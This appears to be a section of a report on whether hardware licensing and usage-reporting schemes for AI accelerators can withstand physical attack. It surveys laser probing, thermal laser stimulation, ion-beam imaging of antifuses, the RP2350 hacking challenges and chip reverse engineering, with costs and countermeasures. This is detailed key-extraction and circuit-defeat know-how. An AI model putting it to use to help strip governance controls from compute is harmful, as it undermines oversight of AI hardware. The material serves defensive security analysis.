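Engineers developed these methods to find faults in chips. As manufacturers added layers of metal wiring, the engineers could no longer see the transistors from the front, so they began looking through the back. Silicon blocks visible light, but near-infrared light with a wavelength above about 1.1 micrometres passes through it because each photon carries too little energy to free an electron in the silicon. A laser of that wavelength, focused through the back, reaches the transistors and partly reflects off them. The voltage on a transistor slightly alters the reflection, and a detector can track the change.

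The attack uses a laser scanning microscope, which is common in failure-analysis laboratories. If the chip is mounted face-down, the attacker only has to remove the cooler and any lid to reach its back. Any wire mesh is on the front of the chip. *Backside IC analysis* (2013), the summary of a ToorCon talk, reports that designers had put their shields there because most attacks had come from that side.

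### Laser attacks on FPGAs

Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017), in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, attacked a commercial 28-nanometre FPGA. (The figure names a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers are newer.) Lecture slides from TU Graz (2021) identify the chip as a Xilinx Kintex-7. In optical probing, the attacker first scans a laser across the chip to map which areas switch at a known frequency, then holds it on one spot to record the signal there. The team started with no knowledge of the decryption circuit's design and did not have to thin or polish the chip. They recovered the decrypted bitstream, so they did not need the key. The optical work and reverse engineering took less than ten working days.

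The reflected signal is so faint that the attacker has to repeat an operation many times and combine the recordings. Xilinx's UltraScale FPGAs have a counter that limits restarts and can erase the key if the attacker exceeds the limit. Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues accepted that the counter made optical probing infeasible and switched to a method that needs only one measurement (*Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*, 2018).

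The target was a 20-nanometre Kintex UltraScale FPGA that kept its 256-bit key in battery-backed memory. In thermal laser stimulation, a laser warms one transistor at a time. The heat creates a tiny voltage, which at certain transistors makes the memory cell draw slightly more current from the battery. Which transistors respond depends on whether the cell holds a 0 or a 1, so plotting the current against the laser's position reveals the key.

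The FPGA was switched off except for the battery supply to this memory, so its defences could not respond. Finding the memory and working out the order of the bits took about seven hours. After that, the team could extract a key in less than 15 minutes, and their software read all seven test keys without an error. Renting the microscope with an operator would cost $300 an hour, or $2,100 for development and about $75 for each key.

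At that rate, reading 10,000 keys would cost $750,000 and take about 15 weeks with one microscope running day and night. Ansari's argument that physical attacks do not scale therefore fails for this FPGA's key memory. An accelerator may be much harder to read, but giving every chip its own key does not by itself make the keys slow to read.

UltraScale FPGAs can also store the key encrypted with a second key that is the same in every UltraScale device. An attacker who reads only the encrypted key cannot decrypt the design, but can copy the encrypted key and the bitstream to another UltraScale FPGA, which will decrypt both and run the design. If a usage-reporting scheme stored its signing keys this way, an owner might be able to copy one accelerator's identity to another.

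### Masked keys and automated reading

Designers often protect a key by masking, which splits each secret bit into several random shares. An attacker must then observe all the shares, and the security proofs assume a limited number of probes. Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory*, showed that a laser removes this limit. They stopped the clock of a 60-nanometre FPGA and varied its supply voltage slightly while the laser scanned it. The variation appeared only in the light from transistors that were on, so a single scan captured the contents of every register in view.

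Krachenfels and colleagues estimate that extracting the key costs $325 for a design with three shares and $540 for one with five, if the attacker knows which registers hold it. They also attacked a two-share design without knowing what each register held. They took snapshots at 12 consecutive clock cycles, which needed 24 hours and would have cost $7,200 in rental. A program that solves logic problems then found the key in under two hours. Extra shares make the attacker's work grow exponentially in power analysis, but the cost of reading known registers with this method grows only in proportion to the number of shares.

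In *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks*, Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues (2021) automated the search for the key. They loaded hundreds of random keys into a sample chip, imaged it after each one, and trained neural networks to recognise the key bits without information about the chip's layout. The equipment costs about $1 million to buy, or about $100,000 for thermal stimulation alone. The rental costs below are their estimates for taking the training images, which an attacker has to do only once for each chip design.

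| Target | Process | Training images | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA key memory, 256-bit key | 20 nm | 50 | $509 |
| Microcontroller memory, 512-bit key, all other cells zero | 180 nm | 100 | about $6,500 |
| Microcontroller memory, 512-bit key, all other cells random | 180 nm | 800 | about $52,000 |
| One block of 16 FPGA registers | 60 nm | 50 | $667 |

The team tested the networks on further images from the training measurements and did not extract an unknown key from a second chip, so this was not quite a complete attack. The method also requires a sample chip whose key the attacker can change, which rules out keys in antifuses. But a chip has to copy an antifuse key into ordinary registers before using it, and the 2020 snapshot method can read registers without any training.

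### Probing through the back

In *Breaking and entering through the silicon* (2013), Helfmeier, Nedospasov and colleagues used a focused ion beam instead of a laser to reach a chip's wiring through its back, and recorded decrypted data from the processor's bus. The team included Christopher Tarnovsky, who had broken the SLE 66. According to the summary of a related Chaos Computer Club talk, *The future of IC analysis*, backside attacks could reach every signal on a device and would also work on complex chips such as smartphone processors. The second claim was optimistic, since eight years later no ion-beam attack on a phone's main processor was publicly known.

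Police laboratories are also interested in the technique. In a Delft University thesis with a supervisor from the Netherlands Forensic Institute, Van der Biezen (2024) investigated connecting a probe through the back of a chip to one of its lowest wires to read the signals on it. An attacker can also use light to change a signal. Plin (2026) did this in *Shoot on (Core)Sight* to switch debugging back on in the RP2350 microcontroller.

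### How small a cell the laser can read

The smallest distance at which a microscope can separate two points is roughly

*R* = 0.61 *λ*/*NA*,

where *λ* is the wavelength and *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. An attacker working through ordinary silicon cannot shorten the wavelength much below a micrometre, so most of the improvement has to come from the lens. The Berlin experiments used conventional lenses and resolved about 1 micrometre. A solid immersion lens, which rests directly on the silicon, raises the numerical aperture to about 3 and improves the resolution to about 200 nanometres. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) concludes from this limit that seeing individual gates becomes very difficult at 7 nanometres and below.

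The size of the cells storing a key, however, is a better guide to whether a laser can read it than the name of the process. The key cells in the 20-nanometre UltraScale measured about 2.8 by 3.1 micrometres, while an ordinary memory cell of that generation is about 0.3 micrometres wide. Lohrke and colleagues think the designers chose large cells for reliability and low leakage. They expected thermal stimulation to work on cells as small as about 2 micrometres across with their own lens, and about 0.47 micrometres with the best immersion lens then available, so ordinary cells are too small for either. Designers can therefore make a secret on an accelerator harder to read, at no extra manufacturing cost, by storing it in small, closely packed cells.

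That protection may not last. Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) pointed out that an attacker needs only some difference between the image of a 0 and the image of a 1, not a view of each transistor. They suggested that neural networks might separate the overlapping signals of neighbouring cells, but had not tried it.

Chip companies also use lasers on much newer chips. In *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* (2024), Kristofor Dickson of the chip maker NXP shows a signal recorded from a transistor in a dense 5-nanometre logic cell. Schlangen, Bhattacherjee and colleagues, including William Lo of Nvidia, describe work below 5 nanometres in *CAD Alignment Methodologies for Accurate and Reliable Optical Fault Isolation* (2025). They report that the gap between optical resolution and feature size is growing, and that it affects laser probing most. Shorter wavelengths would help, but according to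 a roadmap in *Electronic Device Failure Analysis*, using visible light requires thinning the silicon to less than 5 micrometres, which is difficult and risky.

A chip company's engineers have the full layout and can run any test, whereas an owner would first have to recover the layout by destroying samples. The newest process used for the chips in the key-reading experiments described here is 20 nanometres, and Nvidia's H100 is made on a process several generations later. A state could probably read some signals from such a chip with a laser, but it is unknown whether it could read a well-placed key.

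### Defences made of ordinary circuits

An ordinary silicon light sensor is unlikely to detect these lasers because their photons don't free electrons in silicon, which is also why the light gets through. Circuits whose speed changes with temperature can detect the heat instead. One example is a ring oscillator, a loop of inverters that switches continuously and needs only standard transistors. But it needs power, so it could not have protected the switched-off UltraScale.

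A logic-only alarm works only while its transistors keep switching. In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) lowered the supply voltage of 28-nanometre FPGAs so quickly that the transistors stopped switching before the sensors could respond, but the registers kept their contents. The team defeated several published clock and voltage sensors this way, then read secret bits from the stopped chip with a laser. They also read bits without light, by sending high-frequency signals into the power supply and measuring how the chip altered them. A chip that has stopped switching cannot erase its keys, which is a serious problem for logic-only alarms. The countermeasures the team discusses often require changes outside the chip.

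Lohrke and colleagues proposed another defence, a small noise source that draws a fluctuating current from the battery to hide the changes in current that the laser causes. In their test, a laboratory generator supplied the noise, and even the outline of the memory disappeared from the image. A manufacturer could build the circuit with standard processes, but it protects only against attacks that measure current. An accelerator without battery-backed memory does not need it, because it holds no volatile secrets when it is off.

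Moving the key around is more promising in principle. An FPGA can change where a circuit sits by reloading part of itself, and Mitard and colleagues cite work in which this was effective against laser snapshots. A finished accelerator's wiring is fixed, so its designer would have to provide *k* possible registers for each of *n* secret bits, *k* × *n* in all, and choose among them at random in every clock cycle. Krachenfels and colleagues (2020) knew of no existing scheme that did this.

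A probe needle adds a little electrical capacitance to the wire it touches, which slows the signal. *Invasive Attacks*, a research page from the Technical University of Munich, describes small on-chip circuits that detect this delay, but a laser adds no capacitance and so doesn't cause it.

The simplest defence for licensing is to keep no secret on the chip, as in Petrie's main design. This defence does not work for signed usage reports, because the chip needs a private key to sign them.

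### Defences that need a process or packaging step

An opaque coating on the back of the chip would block the laser, but an attacker can scrape off a passive coating. An active coating interacts with the transistors underneath, so the chip can check that the coating is still there. This check needs power, and in 2021 Krachenfels and colleagues knew of no active coating ready for mass production.

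Miura, Okidono and colleagues build the protection into the silicon instead. They bury a winding metal wire in the back of the chip, which raises an alarm if someone breaks it and also shields the circuit from lasers. A bibliography in *Hardware Security for and beyond CMOS Technology* (2020) lists another design, called Nanopyramid, which scrambles the light passing through. Manufacturers could also stack two dies back to back so that neither back is exposed. An article from ASM International, the materials society, gives this as an example of making backside attacks infeasible.

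None of these defenses can be built in logic alone. On an accelerator, they would also have to fit around the cooling, since most of the heat leaves through the back of the die. A thin buried wire might be acceptable, but stacking two hot processors back to back would leave neither with a free surface for a cooler.

### Power wiring on the back

Chip makers are now putting metal on the back of chips for reasons unrelated to security. Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front and reduces voltage losses. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers*, Intel uses it in production for its 18A process, Samsung plans it for its 2-nanometre process, and TSMC plans it for A16. Accelerators made on earlier processes, including the H100, don't have it.

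The metal impedes most optical techniques, including laser stimulation and laser probing, according to a failure-analysis roadmap in *Electronic Device Failure Analysis*, whose contributors included engineers from AMD, Intel and Nvidia. Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells competing electron-beam instruments, considers access from the back effectively impossible unless someone first opens a path with an ion beam. The roadmap adds that the gates of the newest transistors wrap all the way around the channel and hide it from light as well, though a laser may still reach the regions on either side.

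But manufacturers still have to find faults in these chips, and an attacker could borrow the methods they are developing. Intel reports that its validation team found errors it had planted in a test chip with backside power. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (Goh and Wu, 2025) locates faults from the heat that transistors give off and describes a new way to remove the backside metal. *Die Level Fault Isolation* (Ke, Tsai and Lin, 2025) describes using an electron beam on an A16 device. Semiconductor Engineering reports that researchers at Nvidia and the X-ray company Sigray have explored X-rays. Electron beams resolve finer detail than lasers, but they require a vacuum, extensive sample preparation and another way to remove heat.

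Backside power therefore makes optical reading slower and more likely to ruin the chip. To read a live key, an attacker has to keep the circuit powered while cutting through the metal that powers it. Nobody has published how much this adds to the cost of extracting a key, and an attacker who can choose a sample and discard it afterwards does not need to return it to a data centre. Newer processes give a governance scheme this added protection without changes to the licensing circuit, but it does not protect the accelerators that owners already have.

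## Antifuse secrets read out of the Raspberry Pi RP2350

The Berlin researchers read keys from powered memory. A key or count that has to last for years without a battery needs permanent storage, which in a logic-only design usually means antifuses. In September 2024, a team at the security company IOActive reported that it had read data stored in the antifuses of the RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar. Much of the chip industry had believed that reading a key out of antifuses was impractical.

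### Why keys end up in antifuses

*Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) describes the drawbacks of other kinds of memory. Building flash memory into a chip takes extra manufacturing steps (eleven more masks on a 90-nanometre process). Read-only memory adds no steps, but the factory fixes its contents, and hobbyists already extract it in bulk from the chips in old video games. Battery-backed memory can erase itself when someone tampers with it, but the device must include a battery. Ordinary fuses leave a gap that is visible under an electron microscope.

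An antifuse is a modified transistor. In a transistor, a layer of insulator separates the gate, the electrode that switches the transistor on, from the silicon underneath. In an antifuse, part of that layer is thinner than the rest. A high voltage breaks the thin part and leaves a conducting path, which stores a 1, while an intact layer stores a 0. The factory already makes both thicknesses of insulator for other transistors on the chip, so antifuses need no extra manufacturing step.

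Antifuses also seemed secure. The thin layer can be just a nanometre thick, and a scanning electron microscope cannot resolve a hole in it. Synopsys, which designed the RP2350's antifuse memory, advertised that its contents were "virtually impossible to detect" by physical attack or reverse engineering, and academic work had made similar claims. Zonenberg and colleagues knew of at least one well-known security-testing firm that assumed attackers could read flash, read-only memory and fuses, but not antifuses.

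The established way to see the damage was to cut a thin slice from the chip and examine it in a transmission electron microscope, which has a much finer resolution. One commercial laboratory quoted IOActive slightly over $3,000 per slice. Each slice takes about a day and shows one bit, or at most a few neighbouring bits, so Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that reading a 256-bit key would cost more than half a million dollars, even if the attacker knew exactly where it was. Touching each cell with a tiny probe and measuring its resistance is cheaper, but too slow to search a whole memory.

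### The first challenge and its winners

Raspberry Pi, a British maker of low-cost computers, released the RP2350 in August 2024. The chip has most of the features that a firmware-based licensing scheme would rely on. It loads its software from external flash and runs it only if the signature is valid. Antifuses hold the key that decrypts the software, a fingerprint of the public key used to check the signature, and settings that permanently disable the debugging port. The chip also has glitch detectors, which reset it when they sense a disturbance in its power supply.

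Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the antifuses of a locked chip within a month. Nobody did, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. *Security through transparency* announced four winning attacks, and the company paid the full $20,000 for each.

Aedan Cullen attacked the RP2350 while it was reading its settings. The chip reads a known check value alongside them to detect a failing power supply. Cullen cut the power to the antifuses just after one of these checks. The memory kept returning the check value, and the chip used it as its settings, which happened to switch the debugging port back on.

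Marius Muench of the University of Birmingham glitched the supply voltage while the chip handled a restart command sent over USB. The chip skipped one instruction and ran unsigned software. Raspberry Pi had hardened the code that received the command, but the code that carried it out relied on its inputs being safe. According to slides by Muench, Cullen and colleagues for *Security through Transparency*, the glitch detectors suited the chip's normal clock speed, but the USB code ran on a slower clock.

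In *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (2025), Kévin Courdesses, writing as courk, describes firing a laser at the back of the RP2350 just before a signature check. A single pulse made the chip check properly signed software and then run different, unsigned software. The chip's glitch detectors did not detect it. Courdesses built the laser system on a limited budget and published the manufacturing files so that others could build one.

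IOActive won the fourth prize for imaging the antifuses. Hextree, a security company that Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack that used two electromagnetic pulses. The winners and Hextree described all five attacks together in *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025). Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated its glitch detectors, the difficulty of causing several faults in a row and the cost of a laser attack.

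All of these attacks except IOActive's left the stored bits alone and made the chip misread or ignore them. An AI chip that keeps its licence count in antifuses could have the same weakness. If the owner can interfere with the power to the antifuses, the chip may act on an old value even though the stored count is intact. Such an attack is cheap to repeat and leaves the chip working.

### Reading the cells with an ion beam

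IOActive removed the chip's package and polished away the wiring above the antifuses until only the small metal contacts to the cells were left. The team then scanned the contacts with a focused ion beam, which gives them a positive charge. In a programmed cell, the insulator has broken down, so the charge leaks away and the contact looks bright. A blank cell's intact insulator lets the charge build up, which holds back the electrons that form the image and makes the contact look dark. This technique, called passive voltage contrast, has long been used to find manufacturing defects. It works on antifuses because the beam only has to resolve the contact, which is far larger than the hole in the insulator.

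The RP2350 is made on a 40-nanometre process. IOActive took about three days and used two test chips to work out which cell held which bit, then read a block of 4,096 cells in about an hour, not counting most of the preparation. The team's white paper, *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025), estimates that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the method on blank chips, then one to two days for each target chip. An instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory rents one out for about $200 an hour, or two to three times that with an operator.

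Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that each target needs a few hours of beam time. Five hours would cost $1,000 to $3,000, less than a hundredth of their estimate for the older method. Sample preparation adds a day.

The process destroys the chip and sometimes the data. In one test, a different way of removing material set every antifuse in the array to 1. According to the white paper, there is a small chance of damage, but the chip's datasheet, quoted in Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025), describes a moderate chance of destroying the die before the contents can be recovered. An attacker would therefore want several chips with the same key.

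### Two rows at once

The RP2350's antifuses come in pairs that share a contact, so the image shows only whether at least one of the two is programmed. The attacker therefore sees the OR of a key bit and its neighbour. For this reason Raspberry Pi wrote that IOActive had "(almost) demonstrated" the extraction of stored data.

When the neighbouring row is blank, *b* is always 0 and the attacker gets the whole key. Zonenberg and colleagues expect this to be common, because the chip sets access permissions by memory page and many products will store a single key on a page. When the neighbouring row holds random data, a quarter of the pairs read as 0, which means both bits are 0, and three quarters read as 1, which leaves three possible combinations. About 96 bits of a 128-bit key would then remain uncertain, although each would be twice as likely to be 1 as 0. The white paper suggests that an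 attacker could try the remaining candidate keys one by one, but this is realistic only if the neighbouring row is mostly blank.

Users can exploit this limit by storing the opposite of each key bit in the neighbouring cell. Every pair then contains exactly one programmed cell, so the whole page looks bright. IOActive expected that an attacker could defeat this by using the ion beam to disable one row while reading the other, but had not tested the method. Raspberry Pi recommends storing a larger block of data in this way and hashing the whole block to get the key. An attacker who misreads even a few cells then gets the wrong key.

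This defence takes only spare memory and a little software. An active shield would hardly help, because the attacker polishes it away with the rest of the wiring while the chip has no power. Zonenberg and colleagues also recommend encrypting the stored data with a circuit elsewhere on the chip. This makes the first extraction much harder, because an attacker would have to find the circuit among millions of gates. But if every chip uses the same hidden circuit and hardwired key, recovering both from one chip removes the protection from all the others.

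Raspberry Pi released a revised chip called A4 in July 2025. It fixed the weaknesses behind the other four attacks by changing only the wiring layers. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, it did not fix the antifuse weakness.

### A laser attack on the revised chip

In 2026, Plin, then an intern at the French hardware-wallet company Ledger, described using a laser to extract a secret from an A4 chip while leaving the chip working. The permanent "debugging off" setting has eight copies in antifuses and takes effect if at least three are programmed. But a single ordinary register can override the setting while the chip is running, and Plin attacked that register.

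Plin first had to find the register. Transistors give off a faint infrared glow when they switch, so Plin made the register's bits switch repeatedly and compared long-exposure images taken from the back of the chip. The five comparisons took about 55 hours of exposure in total and narrowed the search enough that the successful laser scan covered only 0.006 per cent of the chip's logic area. After this calibration, Plin could restore full debugging access in as little as five seconds, and the access lasted until a full reset of the processor. Plin did this with the chip's glitch detectors on their most sensitive setting.

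Debugging access alone did not reveal the secret, because the chip's software locks that part of the memory at every start-up. Plin got around the lock with a rescue reset, a feature for recovering chips with faulty software, which stops the chip before its software can set the lock. Plin then repeated the laser attack and read out the 128-bit test secret without changing the contents of the antifuses.

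The equipment cost about $250,000. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes the preparation as destructive, but the damage was to the package. The team soldered the opened chip onto a new board and repaired its ground connection with a copper wire. Plin tested only one chip, so the time needed to repeat the attack on others is unknown. Courdesses had successfully attacked the original chip with a cheaper laser, but nobody has shown that such a system could carry out Plin's attack.

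For AI chips, this kind of laser is better suited to extracting a key than to keeping a chip unlocked. It needs access to the back of the die, where an accelerator has its cooler, and in Plin's attack the change disappeared at the next full reset. An owner would need to extract a signing key only once. Plin recommends using redundant copies to protect every step between the stored setting and the register that acts on it, which a designer can do in ordinary logic.

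### The second challenge

A second contest opened with the A4 release, with another $20,000 prize for a practical attack on the software that decrypts the RP2350's programs. This time contestants had to use power analysis. The software masks its secret values with random shares and shuffles the order of its operations.

Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* described the software as "thus far unvanquished" after about three months. After almost six months without a winner, the company made the contest easier by switching off the shuffling (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, Raspberry Pi). The company's own tests could tell a key of all zeros from a key of all ones, but could not narrow down a real key much. It moved the deadline to 30 April 2026 and then to 31 October, and appears not to have announced a winner since.

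*Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (2026) points out that the software cannot be second-order secure because it reuses its third share across many values, apparently as a simplification. *Second-order* security means that an attacker who combines measurements of two values at a time learns nothing about the key, and it normally takes three independent shares. The reuse is a theoretical weakness and does not by itself give an attacker the key.

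Careful software thus seems to have resisted power analysis better than the rest of the chip resisted lasers and ion beams. But the antifuses store the decryption key, so an attacker who images them does not need power analysis to get it.

### Keys made from manufacturing variation

Some chips derive a key from tiny random differences between transistors that are meant to be identical, instead of having one programmed in. The circuit that does this is called a physical unclonable function, or PUF. The output of many PUFs changes slightly as the temperature changes or the chip ages. One way to make it stable is to apply a high voltage to a pair of transistors until the insulator in one of them breaks down. Chance determines which one breaks, and that sets the bit permanently.

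These PUFs also had a reputation for being unreadable under a microscope. Saraza-Canflanca, Fodor and colleagues, from the research institute imec and KU Leuven, tested this in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Oxide-Breakdown-Based PUF* on one sample made with a commercial 28-nanometre process. They had the wiring removed and the cells scanned with an electron microscope. The contacts of broken transistors tended to look darker than those of intact ones. Their software compared the two transistors in each pair and read 1,503 of 1,504 bits correctly.

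It could also flag doubtful readings. Discarding pairs of similar brightness removed only seven bits, including the misread one. An attacker could try all 128 combinations of those seven bits.

The method requires separate contacts for the two transistors in a pair, which this PUF has and the RP2350's antifuses lack. Storing opposite bits side by side hides the key on the RP2350 because the two cells share a contact. With separate contacts, it would help the attacker, who could compare each cell with its opposite. Chip designers should therefore check the memory's layout before relying on this defence.

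### One key per chip, or one for all

Reading antifuses destroys the chip, so the value of the attack depends on whether chips share a secret key. If they do, the attack is a class break, because the owner has to read only one chip to get the key for all of them. Based on the RP2350 figures, that would take a little over two weeks at most.

If each chip has its own key, reading 10,000 keys would take 10,000 to 20,000 days of laboratory work and destroy 10,000 chips. The owner would gain little beyond the ability to sign usage reports as if they came from the destroyed chips. Raspberry Pi advises its customers to use a different key in each device so that breaking one does not expose the rest.

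Antifuses with individual keys are thus much safer against ion-beam imaging than the battery-backed memory in the UltraScale FPGAs, from which the Berlin team could take a key in 15 minutes without destroying the chip. This advantage holds only if there is no faster way to read a key from a working chip. Plin's attack was such a way on the RP2350, and reading the key from ordinary registers while the chip uses it might be another.

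Individual keys also create work for the licensing authority. If licences rely on a secret shared between the chip and the authority, the authority has to store every chip's key or derive them all from a master key. Anyone who steals the stored keys or the master key doesn't need a laboratory to extract secrets from the chips. Public-key signatures avoid this problem. For usage reports, the chip can generate its own private key and give the authority only the public key. Zonenberg and colleagues recommend individual keys, public-key methods or both, so that permanent memory holds no long-lived, high-value secret.

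A usage count isn't secret, so an owner gains nothing by reading it, and IOActive's method does not reset it. The same is true of the antifuse licence counters in Petrie's off-switch design. To get more use, the owner has to stop new bits from being written or, as Cullen did, make the chip misread the old ones.

### Antifuses on newer chips

Nvidia's H100 is made on a 5-nanometre-class process, and nobody has published an antifuse read-out on a chip that advanced. Zonenberg and colleagues argue that the same physics applies across manufacturers, processes and cell designs, but Raspberry Pi noted that the researchers had not tested other antifuse designs or processes. The Leuven result extends the evidence to 28 nanometres, for a related but different kind of cell.

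Part of the argument should hold on any process, because a memory works only if its programmed and blank cells differ electrically, which leaves a difference to measure. An accelerator's complexity would not protect the secrets much. The attacker can ruin the rest of the die as long as the small block of antifuses survives, whereas someone editing the chip has to keep billions of transistors working.

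It is less certain whether an ion beam could reveal the difference. Transistors at 5 nanometres are shaped differently from those at 40, and their contacts are smaller and closer together, which makes the contacts harder to image separately and easier to damage. An antifuse cell may be larger than ordinary logic because it has to withstand a high programming voltage, but the dimensions of the antifuses in AI accelerators are not public. There are also no figures for how many chips an attacker would ruin, though a state would readily sacrifice many accelerators for a key that unlocked every chip it owned.

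## Imaging a chip layer by layer to recover its design

To run an accelerator without a licence, an owner can alter the circuit that halts it, but first has to find that circuit. Petrie's licence check would use about one in every two million transistors on an H100. An edit in the wrong place would not disable the check and might ruin the chip. A few attacks, such as Cullen's power cut on the RP2350, don't require knowing the chip's layout, and a state might steal the design files. Otherwise, the owner has to recover at least part of the design from the silicon.

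### From silicon to a list of gates

*A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering* (Azriel, Speith and colleagues, 2021) divides reverse engineering a chip into two steps. Netlist extraction turns the physical chip into a list of its gates and their connections, and specification discovery works out what those gates do. Azriel and colleagues consider extraction fairly well understood, with established techniques throughout the industry.

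The electrons in a scanning electron microscope do not travel far into a chip, so each image shows only the exposed surface. Analysts therefore have to strip and photograph the layers one by one and stitch the images together.

A chip has many gates, but repetition makes them easier to recognise. Designers build most logic from standard cells, which are ready-made layouts for small functions such as NAND (whose output is 0 only when all its inputs are 1). A cell library typically holds a few hundred types, and copies of a type look the same except that some are rotated or mirrored. Once analysts have identified a type, software can find its copies and trace the wires between cells.

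The resulting netlist has no names and no divisions into modules. A 32-bit number that the designer handled as one object is now 32 separate wires in no particular order.

### A test on four chips

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) tested how well imaging can reveal changes made to a chip during manufacturing. Team member Thorben Moos had designed four chips and had them manufactured. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the team could not alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the design files. The others then had to find the differences between the chips and the altered files without knowing what or where they were.

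Each chip differed from its design file in ten places. Four contained a logic cell where the file showed only filler, and six contained a different type of cell. The team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer, where the cells are. Software aligned the images with the design file, cut out every cell and compared it with a reference image of the cell type listed in the file.

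| Process | Cells | Area | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 h | 2 h |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 h | 3 h |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 h | 5 h |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 h | 4 h |

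In total, Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris caused 161 of these. On the 28-nanometre chip, a single speck can hide a whole row of cells. The team thought better images would help, and Steffen Becker, one of its leaders, pointed out that some electron microscopes are designed for chips and that a clean room would keep the dust away.

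In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) found all 40 changes in the same images by comparing the positions of the vias in each cell, so the images were only part of the problem. Their method raised many more false alarms at 65 nanometres. However, they also found pairs of cells with different functions but identical via patterns: five in the 28-nanometre library, one each at 90 and 40 nanometres, and none at 65. Most pairs were a cell and its logical inverse, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which flips it.

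Sharper images of the same kind would not separate these pairs. Microscopy that shows doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, might separate them, but imaging a whole die this way would be expensive. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse on newer processes, though they had only one 28-nanometre library to judge from. An owner recovering an unknown design would face the same ambiguity, but could probably resolve many cases by checking how a working chip behaves.

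### Working without the design file

Puschner and colleagues had a much easier task than an owner with no design file. The file gave their software the expected position and type of each cell, so it only had to check whether the image matched. They needed to image only one layer, and a person could look through the 517 flagged cells by eye. An owner without the file also has to image every wiring layer and trace the connections, with no list to check the result against. One missed via can disconnect a signal in the recovered design, and the error may go unnoticed until a simulation fails.

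An accelerator's size adds to the work. The H100's die measures roughly 800 square millimetres. At the rate at which the 28-nanometre chip was imaged, one layer would take about 30,000 hours, which is almost three and a half years on one microscope or two months on twenty. The true figure could be higher, because smaller features need finer images and there are more than a dozen wiring layers. It could also be lower, because the upper layers are coarse and dedicated microscopes should be faster. A state could afford this, but it would be a large project.

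The owner can reduce the area to be imaged by first finding roughly where the circuit is. Plin located a register on the RP2350 from the infrared glow of its switching transistors, and a licence check that runs at every start-up might be found the same way. At the H100's average density, 40,000 transistors fit into a square about 20 micrometres across. At the 28-nanometre rate, photographing one layer of that square would take less than a minute, and nearly all the effort would go into preparing the sample. A compact licensing circuit is therefore much easier to recover than a scattered one, though the owner would still have to trace its output to wherever it halts the chip.

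### What five thousand gates took to understand

*Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (Klix, Albartus and colleagues, 2024) measured the effort of specification discovery on an FPGA in the iPhone 7 that Apple calls Maggie. Its bitstream was unencrypted and came with the phone's public firmware, so the team could convert it into a netlist without imaging anything. Understanding the netlist, which had 5,046 gates, still took months.

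The team began by simplifying the netlist and grouping gates into structures such as adders and registers. Through automated and manual work, it assigned 83 per cent of the gates to a structure. Control logic, which determines what the rest of the circuit does and when, was the hardest part. Maggie's control circuits were so interwoven that the team often could not separate them even by hand.

To get around this, they built a small adapter that sat between Maggie and the phone's circuit board, used it to record the signals going in and out, and replayed those signals in a simulation of the netlist. After many more weeks of following the data through the simulation, they had a short program that reproduced Maggie's calculations. They couldn't interpret it themselves, so they gave it to a signal-processing expert. Maggie turned out to control the motor that makes the home button feel as if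 it clicks.

The team spent much of the time writing reusable tools. With these tools, they recovered a similar but smaller design in a few days. However, they had no general solution for control logic, which is part of any circuit that halts a chip. Klix and colleagues also consider ordinary chips harder to reverse-engineer than FPGAs because imaging introduces errors, and they expect mainly attackers with the resources of a state to try.

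The owner of an AI chip may need to understand much less. To disable a licence check, they only need to recognise the check and trace where its result goes, and cryptography is easy to recognise. *Recovering Symmetric Cryptography from Hardware Circuits* presents HAWKEYE, a tool that searches a netlist for symmetric ciphers whose design is unknown. On an open-source security chip with 424,341 gates, it found all the major ciphers in 44 seconds. Petrie's main design uses public-key signatures, which HAWKEYE does not look for, but the large multipliers that signatures need would probably stand out too.

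### Leading-edge chips and X-rays

Commercial firms such as Canada's TechInsights take apart the newest processors and sell the results to competitors and patent lawyers, so physical imaging works on leading-edge chips. However, these firms' public reports usually show cross-sections and selected blocks, and nobody has published a complete netlist of a modern AI accelerator.

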